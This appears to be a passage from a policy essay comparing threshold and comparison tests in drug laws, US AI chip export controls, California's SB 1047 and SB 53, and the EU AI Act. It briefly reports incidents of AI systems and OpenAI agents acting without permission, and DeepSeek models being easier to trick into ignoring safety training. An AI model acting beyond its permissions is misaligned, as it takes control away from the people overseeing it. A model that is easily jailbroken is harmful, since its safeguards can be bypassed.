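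Chemists still have reasons to make unlisted drugs, even though they can't design around a ban on every psychoactive effect without making a drug that does nothing. They can sell to countries with narrower laws. And although the Act ended the open market in Britain, the heavier penalties still depended on whether a drug was listed. In 2017 the average prison sentence for possessing a psychoactive substance with intent to supply was 10 months, compared with 19 months for producing or supplying a Class B drug.

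### New Zealand's low-risk test

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 also banned unapproved products by their effect. It covered psychoactive effects "by any means", which avoided the trouble Britain later had over poppers. But a company could apply to sell a product if it proved the product posed no more than a low risk of harm to users. The government expected a small, regulated market in recreational drugs, with sellers paying for the safety tests.

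While officials set up the full system, they let several dozen existing products stay on sale under interim approvals. Complaints grew about synthetic cannabis and the shops selling it, and in May 2014 Parliament cancelled every interim approval. After protests over animal testing, it also barred the expert committee that assesses products from relying on animal trials to show that a product is safe, though the committee may still use them as evidence that a product is too dangerous.

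No product has since won approval, so New Zealand's licensing scheme is still law but works as a ban in practice. Scientists normally test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, and ethics committees are reluctant to allow human trials without those results. A company therefore has no practical way to show that its product is low-risk. The expense would put off many applicants anyway, especially as the pleasure a product gives doesn't count in its favour, whereas a medicine can win approval despite serious side effects if it helps patients enough.

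An AI law could similarly ban the release of any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, without naming Mythos or any other reference model. It would need an agreed test of that ability, and it would have to specify whether indirect help counts, such as writing software that designs the pathogen. It would also need exemptions, perhaps for vaccine laboratories, because medicine uses some of the same knowledge. If the law made developers prove that a model was safe, regulators would first have to make sure a safe model could pass the test.

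## US limits on AI chips and the chips designed to fit under them

US export controls on AI chips use figures that the manufacturer publishes, such as how many calculations a chip can do per second, whereas the drug laws depend on a substance's structure or effect. Since 2022 the government has used these limits to try to keep the most powerful chips out of China, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly built products that fall just under them. The rules and the chips' specifications are public, which makes this the best-documented case of a company designing products around AI regulation.

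### A limit modelled on the A100

The controls began with a named product, the A100, which was then Nvidia's main chip for training AI. On 26 August 2022 the government sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for stated exports. The letter covered the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100. According to Nvidia's summary for investors, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, it also covered future Nvidia chips that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". To be covered, a chip had to reach the thresholds for both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.

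Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule that applied to all companies and set a threshold for each property. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both thresholds.

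The data rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sending each other their results. Slow connections leave the chips idle part of the time. But the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a chipmaker could avoid it by reducing whichever property mattered less to its customers.

By early November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with four of its twelve links to other chips switched off, which lowered the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it similarly lowered the H100's rate from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. The H800 kept the H100's processing score for AI work, about 15,800, which was more than three times the limit.

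Slower links are a handicap, but engineers can partly work around it by making the chips communicate less or compute while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did both when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rule after learning that chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the data rate from the test, according to the National Law Review, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself. The A800 and H800 both now needed licences. The bureau also renamed the score "total processing performance" and rewrote the instructions for calculating it, because companies had pointed out that there was more than one way to do so.

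With only a processing limit, buyers could have ordered more chips of a smaller size. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496, but its density would still have been 6.0. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600, so both halves would have needed licences.

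A lower tier covered chips that were less powerful but still useful for training. It included data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send some of these chips to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800, and Nvidia used that exemption too. Its best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so at the end of 2023 the company launched a version for China with 11 per cent fewer processing cores.

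### How the H20 fitted

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, which it "explicitly designed to comply" with the limits (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*, 2025). The chip does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its processing score is 296 × 8, or 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

Even below 2,400, a chip that scored at least 1,600 had to keep its density under 3.2. The H20, which scored 2,368, therefore needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. The rule thus encouraged Nvidia to sell an unusually large chip with most of its processing capacity switched off. A score of 2,400 would have required more than 1,500 square millimetres, far more than a factory can print as a single piece.

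Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. Memory bandwidth often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes about 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic (two operations per parameter) takes less than half a millisecond. The banned H100 does the arithmetic far faster but reads only 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds and is slower than the H20 at this job.

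The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for all of them but has to repeat the arithmetic for each. In this simplified example, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its reading at about 37 users, and the H100's does at nearly 300. Training is like serving many users, since the chip processes huge batches of text together, so the H20 is much worse than the H100 at it. Verdict likewise described the H20 as no match for Nvidia's best chips in training but suitable for running models.

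Training a model can involve running it. Late in training, a model may produce millions of attempts at problems so that its developers can reward the good ones, and the H20 does this kind of work well. One group, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, wrote in 2025 that Tencent had put H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely broke a separate rule on chips for supercomputers.

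### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and "equivalents" of either chip (Fortune, 2025). According to Nvidia's filing, an equivalent was any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its data rate to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government was again naming a chip and covering others like it, but now the named chip was the one Nvidia had designed to avoid the previous rule.

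Before the requirement took effect, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its total revenue, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company couldn't modify that generation of chips any further for China.

The government reversed its position in July as part of a trade truce, Fortune (2025) reported, and began granting H20 licences in August. Nvidia made only about $60 million from the licensed sales, partly because Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

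In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 but faster memory. The H200 scores nearly seven times as much as the H20, so the government was willing to license a chip far above every limit it had set since 2022. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff on each sale by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

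This time China was the main obstacle. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast.

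### The position at the end of 2026

By then Chinese companies could also use powerful chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting its chips between linked buildings. Limits on performance density similarly stop operators from getting around the controls by splitting the work between smaller chips.

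The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. If that is even roughly right, the trade outside the old limits had become much larger than the trade in chips designed to fit under them.

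Congress is close to adding its own limit. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would ban selling China chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The government could still license H200 sales case by case.

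### Did the limits work?

The answer depends partly on which redesign one looks at. These are the published figures for the server versions of the six chips.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate to other chips (GB a second) | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
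| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 support the view that numerical limits fail. Buyers lost some communication speed but no processing power, and the government concluded that the chips were nearly as good for training as the originals. An open comparison might have worked better. The A800 is an A100 with some links switched off, and a jury would very likely find the two "substantially similar". Nvidia could sell the A800 without worrying about that question because the government had published exact limits.

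The H20 is better evidence that numerical limits can work. A company would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, along with the electricity, space and connections for the extra six. This substantially restricted training, and Nvidia couldn't avoid the restriction because the rule was now based on the property that training mostly depends on. The same limit hardly restricted running models, which shows that one number can't restrict two uses that depend on different properties.

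Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This is some evidence that the legal chips weren't nearly as good, since companies would otherwise have had little reason to go to the trouble of using banned ones. But the same report also suggests that the limits didn't keep better chips out of reach, and that a more careful threshold wouldn't have helped, because the companies may have used banned chips in other countries.

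The limits may also have helped China's own chipmakers, much as controls on fentanyl analogues may have helped sellers of nitazenes. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. That would explain why China turned away most of the H200s. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the limits may not have caused the policy.

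### Redesigns and revisions

Nvidia adapted to the October 2022 rule much faster than the government revised it. The A800 was on sale about a month after the rule, and the H800 followed about four months later. The government took just over a year to revise the rule, roughly as long as the DEA took to list XLR-11 after Zencense began using it. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 for 11 months and the H800 for seven, and the chips they bought kept working afterwards. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the H800 became subject to the limits.

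Nvidia and the government both moved more slowly in the second round. Press reports described the H20 within weeks of the October 2023 revision, and Nvidia began selling it in 2024. The government didn't restrict the chip until April 2025, almost 18 months after the revision.

Nvidia could move quickly because it switched off parts of an existing chip instead of designing a new one each time. The August 2022 letter had also given it several weeks' warning of which properties would matter. The bureau had to study the new chips, consult other agencies and answer 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. It tried to save time by putting rules into force before the public had commented. When companies asked for longer notice, it replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

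The government could restrict chips far faster by letter than by rule. The August 2022 letter took effect immediately, and in October 2023 the government used another to apply the new limits to Nvidia's most powerful chips weeks before the rule's start date. Officials can restrict a chip by letter as soon as they learn about it, but the letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can keep selling a similar chip until it gets a letter too.

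## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

For a few months in 2024, a California bill used both a compute threshold and a comparison to define which AI models it covered. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that met a comparison clause. The bill required developers of covered models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Most of these duties began before training, so a company needed to know early whether the bill covered its next model.

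### The comparison clause

The clause covered a model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Performance was measured by "benchmarks commonly used" for state-of-the-art models.

*Legal Considerations* explains the clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would then take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. The comparison clause would cover both later models even though they fall below the numerical threshold.

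The clause fixed the reference in 2024, but no model trained with 10^26 operations was on the market that year. According to Maldonado, the first to pass that threshold was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Anyone applying the clause in 2024 would have had to start from the largest known models, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, and guess how much better a model with twice the compute would be. The reference was therefore hypothetical, like the ordinary burglary in *Johnson*. Grok 3 could have served as a stand-in later, though a developer might have objected that some of the model's performance came from 2025 methods.

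The word "expected" made the test a forecast. A disappointing model would still have been covered if a reasonable person had expected it to do well, and a surprisingly strong one might not have been. It also wasn't clear whose methods the forecast should assume. Assuming ordinary methods would have given every developer the same compute limit in any given year, while assuming the developer's own would have covered a company with better engineers at a lower level of compute than its rivals. The wording suggests the developer's own methods, because "it" refers to the particular model, but *Legal Considerations* discusses the clause as if an agency could work out one figure for each year.

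The bill named no benchmarks, and the ones in common use change as models improve. Many models from 2026 would score near the maximum on 2024 tests, so those tests would barely distinguish them. Using 2026 tests instead would require finding a suitable 2024 model and running it on them. The clause also gave no guidance on a model that scored higher than the reference model in mathematics but lower in law.

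### What a developer would have had to work out

A company planning to train a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the numerical threshold, could have trained several much smaller versions, measured how their scores rose with compute, and extrapolated to the full size. It would also have had to choose the benchmarks, estimate the reference model's scores on them, and decide how close counted as "similar". The Attorney General, who could have sought civil penalties, might have disputed any of these choices.

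This would have been hardest for smaller companies. A leading laboratory in 2026 would hardly need the exercise, because its new models are plainly better than anything from 2024. The doubtful cases would be models at about the 2024 level, which are now mostly cheap models from developers with less money for forecasts and lawyers.

The bill had a second comparison, which could exempt a developer from most of the duties. Before training, a developer could exempt a covered model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". It could also use another exempt model as the reference. Capability should not drift upward through a chain of these exemptions, as it could under a "similar to" test, because if C is no more capable than B, and B is no more capable than A, then C is no more capable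 than A. A developer that made an honest mistake about an exemption could avoid liability by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it complied.

### The cost floor and the veto

On 5 June 2024 the bill's sponsors in the Assembly replaced the comparison clause with a cost floor. To be covered, a model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and need over $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. *Legal Considerations* attributes the Assembly's amendments to objections that the bill would stifle innovation. Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the bill's opponents that summer, and much of the argument was about start-ups and developers of open-weight models.

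Both changes make sense as a response to that worry. The clause would have brought more small developers under the law every year as methods improved, and the compute threshold alone would have done the same as chips got cheaper. The clause had widened the definition because a model could qualify under it without meeting the compute threshold, whereas the cost floor narrowed the definition because a model had to meet both the floor and the threshold.

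At first the $100 million floor would have made no difference, since 10^26 operations cost more than that. But the margin wasn't large. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. If the price fell to $1.40, the cost would be $98 million and the law would no longer cover the model.

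The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, so the threshold could be updated without comparing models to a reference model. The $100 million cost floor, which only the Legislature could have changed, would have limited the effect of lowering the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25, so a threshold below that figure would have covered no additional models.

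Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The deleted clause would have partly addressed this objection, because it could cover a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. It wouldn't have covered a small model that was good only at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens, because the benchmarks had to measure general performance.

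### Models made from other models

SB 1047 also had rules about derivative models, which mostly determined who was responsible for a modified model. In the June version, a "derivative model" was a copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. The main duties fell on developers of non-derivative models. The original developer's safety protocol therefore had to address what other people might make from its model, which is a heavy burden for a company that lets anyone download the weights.

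The June amendments limited this burden. A model stopped being derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. The final version replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model.

Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another uses 4 × 10^25 more to make it better at finding security flaws. The result is still derivative under the June wording, because the extra training is only 20 per cent of the original, but it is a covered model in its own right under the final wording. The fixed amount was also easier to apply, because the second company would know its own compute but could apply the percentage only if the first had published the original's.

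Neither version dealt clearly with distillation. A distilled model need not contain any of the stronger model's weights, so it isn't a copy in the ordinary sense. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models expressly. A company that deliberately trains on another model's answers can tell that such a rule applies to it, and has the data to show it. The rule is less clear for a company that trains on internet text, some of which AI models wrote. Outsiders also have trouble proving distillation without the training records. In March 2026, New York's legislators removed both the distillation provision and a $100 million cost floor like California's.

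### Three states choose the same number

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped coverage of models below the compute threshold. They removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead had the Department of Technology advise the Legislature each year. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three other business associations wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported it.

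In about 16 months, California had moved from a comparison to a number that an agency could update, and then to a number that only the Legislature can change. The law protects start-ups with a test based on the company's revenue instead of the model's cost, which left little need for a cost floor. Among developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. Smaller developers have lighter duties.

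*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's amended RAISE Act adopted California's language, and Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill in the House of Representatives match it. A shared definition lets a company make one calculation for all three states, which is probably a large part of its appeal. The three states probably could not have kept a comparison clause uniform, because each state's courts would have decided for themselves what "similar" meant.

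### What counts toward 10^26

As AGORA reproduces the text, SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) or other material changes. A developer therefore has to keep a running total. If it trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds three rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^25 each, the second round brings the total to exactly 10^26, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and the third takes it over. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same method should apply there.

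The count includes only the computing done during training. Maldonado points out that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while answering questions, which the count leaves out.

Someone who modifies another company's model also seems to escape the law's duties. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. In the example above, the company that spent 4 × 10^25 operations on a published model would have a frontier model, because the original training counts toward the model's total. But the company itself used less than half the necessary compute, so on the most natural reading it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered the company.

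Distillation leaves another gap. A laboratory could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a smaller one trained on its answers with 4 × 10^25 operations. The larger model would make the laboratory a frontier developer, and if the laboratory's revenue were high enough, it would have to send the state summaries of the risks from using that model internally. But it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model, which the public would use.

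### The threshold at the end of 2026

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, and many "considerably less", in a passage that backslashN quotes. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, then clarified that the figures included the later stages of training. The state laws count reinforcement learning toward their total, and it might have pushed the models over 10^26 if the figures had left it out. Unless the states count differently from Anthropic, some of the most capable models of 2026 were never legally frontier models.

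Vladimir Nesov's reply on the same forum page shows how this can happen. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. Nesov offered the figure as some comfort to people who want to monitor compute, since 10^26 operations is still a lot. But a law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations can miss a new model while covering a year-old one with the same abilities. Nesov also speculates that one of the Claude Opus models may have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos. New York's deleted provision was about models trained this way.

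The deleted comparison clause would almost certainly have covered the strongest of these Claude models. They perform far better than any model that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024, and a jury could see this without closely comparing benchmarks.

Older models trained with less compute would have been harder to classify. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models, which had used at most about half the threshold. Experts could easily have disagreed about whether V3 was "similar" to a hypothetical model trained with twice the compute of those closed models.

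DeepSeek's later models also fell below California's compute threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after SB 53 became law. US government tests had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety training, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The clause's fixed 2024 reference would have captured strong models, but by 2026 it would also have covered a growing number of small models that merely equalled the best of 2024, whether or not they posed any danger. The EU avoids this problem by comparing models with the most advanced ones of the day.

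### The case for a certain but leaky rule

Despite the gaps in the 10^26 threshold, developers can determine in advance whether they meet it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 largely for its clear and limited scope, while accepting that a fixed number can become a poor measure of the capability it was meant to capture.

The gaps also matter less than a list of uncovered models suggests, because many of the duties apply to the company rather than to individual models. If Mythos or Fable used more than 10^26 operations, as Nesov believes, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework and protect employees who report dangers, even if every other Claude model is below the threshold. The law also doesn't forbid anyone to release a model, so when it fails to cover one, the public loses a report and the state may not hear of an accident. Legislators expected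 some of these gaps. They encouraged developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold, and wrote in the law that such models might one day need further legislation.

These are good reasons to prefer a number in a law about transparency, but they hold only if someone updates the number in time. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of supercomputers by the number of operations they could perform. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years, according to *Legal Considerations*, the controls were "ineffective at best". A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are, and better methods make it easier to stay below that threshold.

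California may also attach heavier duties to its definitions. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting proposals, which include compulsory outside testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Gaps in the definitions would then matter more, because a model that fell outside them could escape a shutdown order, not just a reporting duty, and do serious harm. The proposals would apply the basic safety standards to all AI companies, so those standards would not depend on the definitions,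 but they would also cover many harmless products.

The Department of Technology must deliver its first annual review of the definition by 1 January 2027. The review must consider simplicity, early notice and outside verification. The comparison clause of May 2024 would do badly on all three, so the department is more likely to recommend a different number than a return to "similar or greater performance".

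## The EU AI Act: comparison with the most advanced models and with a safe one

The European Union's AI Act still uses the kind of comparison that California abandoned. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The reference is whichever models lead the field at the time.

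Developers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

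The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A model's classification therefore matters much more in Europe than under California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

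### Two routes into the regulated group

Under Article 51, the extra duties apply to any model that has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, and the duties then apply to that model too. The Act calls both kinds of model "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

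The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. But the legal test is still comparison with the most advanced models, which a model can match with fewer operations or fail to match with more.

The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", which tests to use, or how close a score has to be to "match". The law firm DLA Piper concludes on its blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that this gives the Commission broad leeway. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests running models on a varied set of benchmarks and using statistics to reduce the results to one or a few measures of general capability. The Commission could then compare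 each model with the leaders on the same scale. The study isn't the Commission's official position, and someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

The Commission must use the criteria in Annex XIII when it considers designating a model as equivalent. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the first of these, which are the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The annex also covers benchmark results, the kinds of input and output a model handles, and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The Commission could therefore designate a very popular model even if its capabilities were well behind those of the most advanced models.

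### From notification to a decision

The procedure in *Article 52* of the Act starts with the developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this should work. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

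Developers have to reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep checking its total, because later training counts too.

The guidelines also deal with two problems that arose in California. If a company develops its own model further after the main training run, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, so a laboratory probably couldn't avoid the duties by selling only a small model distilled from its own large one. A company that modifies somebody else's regulated model takes on the duties if the modification uses more than a third of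 the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a fallback that SB 1047's percentage test lacked.

A developer can argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", its model doesn't pose systemic risks. The simplest argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer can support this with benchmark results or, if training hasn't finished, forecasts from smaller models. The Commission also advises it to include details of the model's design and data. The Commission will accept the argument only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations should therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption than one that used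 twenty times as much.

A developer can also argue that its model is harmless despite matching the most advanced models, but it can't use its safeguards as evidence. The Commission reasons that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody has to keep managing. This resembles the British rule on laughing gas in one respect, since both assess what a product can do before assessing the precautions taken with it.

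The developer has to comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the developer receives the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable.

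If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the legal test, the Commission can designate the model itself. The duties then apply from the date the model met the test, and the developer may face a fine. When the Commission designates a model as equivalent under Annex XIII, the duties start only when the developer learns of the decision. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

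The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the regulated group, although it can protect trade secrets. The list gives other companies a better guide than a jury's verdict in an American drug prosecution, because the Commission decides each model's status once, with reasons, and the decision doesn't depend on which experts a defendant can afford.

### When the best models improve

Suppose a company released one of the world's best models in August 2025, and several rivals had overtaken it by December 2026. The older model can still do everything it could before, including, say, helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. On a literal reading of Article 3(64), it no longer has high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risks as risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, so the older model's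 dangers would no longer count as systemic risks even though they hadn't changed.

The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability. But the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". It also says that a model enters the regulated group as soon as it meets the test, and the guidelines contain no rule for removing a model when competitors' models improve.

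The procedure supports the view that older models remain classified as presenting systemic risk. A developer may present its arguments against classification when it notifies the Commission, not whenever the field advances. The presumption depends on the compute used to train the model, which never falls. Only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can be reassessed, to determine whether they still present systemic risks under the annex's criteria. Those criteria include a model's parameters, data and number of users, which a rival's better model doesn't reduce.

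A designated developer could still argue that the arrival of stronger models is a new reason for reassessment, because the annex exists to identify capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also change the threshold. If it raised the figure to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would lose the presumption. Neither the Act's definition nor the guidelines make clear whether that model would leave the group or stay because it had once qualified.

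Even if older models remain subject to the extra duties, newer models with the same capabilities may avoid them. Suppose another company trains a model in December 2026 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations that performs exactly as well as the model from August 2025. The company must notify the Commission, but it can truthfully say that its model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties will apply to the older model but not the newer one, even though both pose the same dangers.

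This difference would make some sense if the older abilities were already so widespread that one more model added little danger, but that depends on the safeguards. If the existing models reliably refuse to help with pathogens and the new one doesn't, the new model could add a great deal of danger despite being technically unremarkable. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII, but would have to explain why its capabilities or impact were "equivalent" to those of much stronger models.

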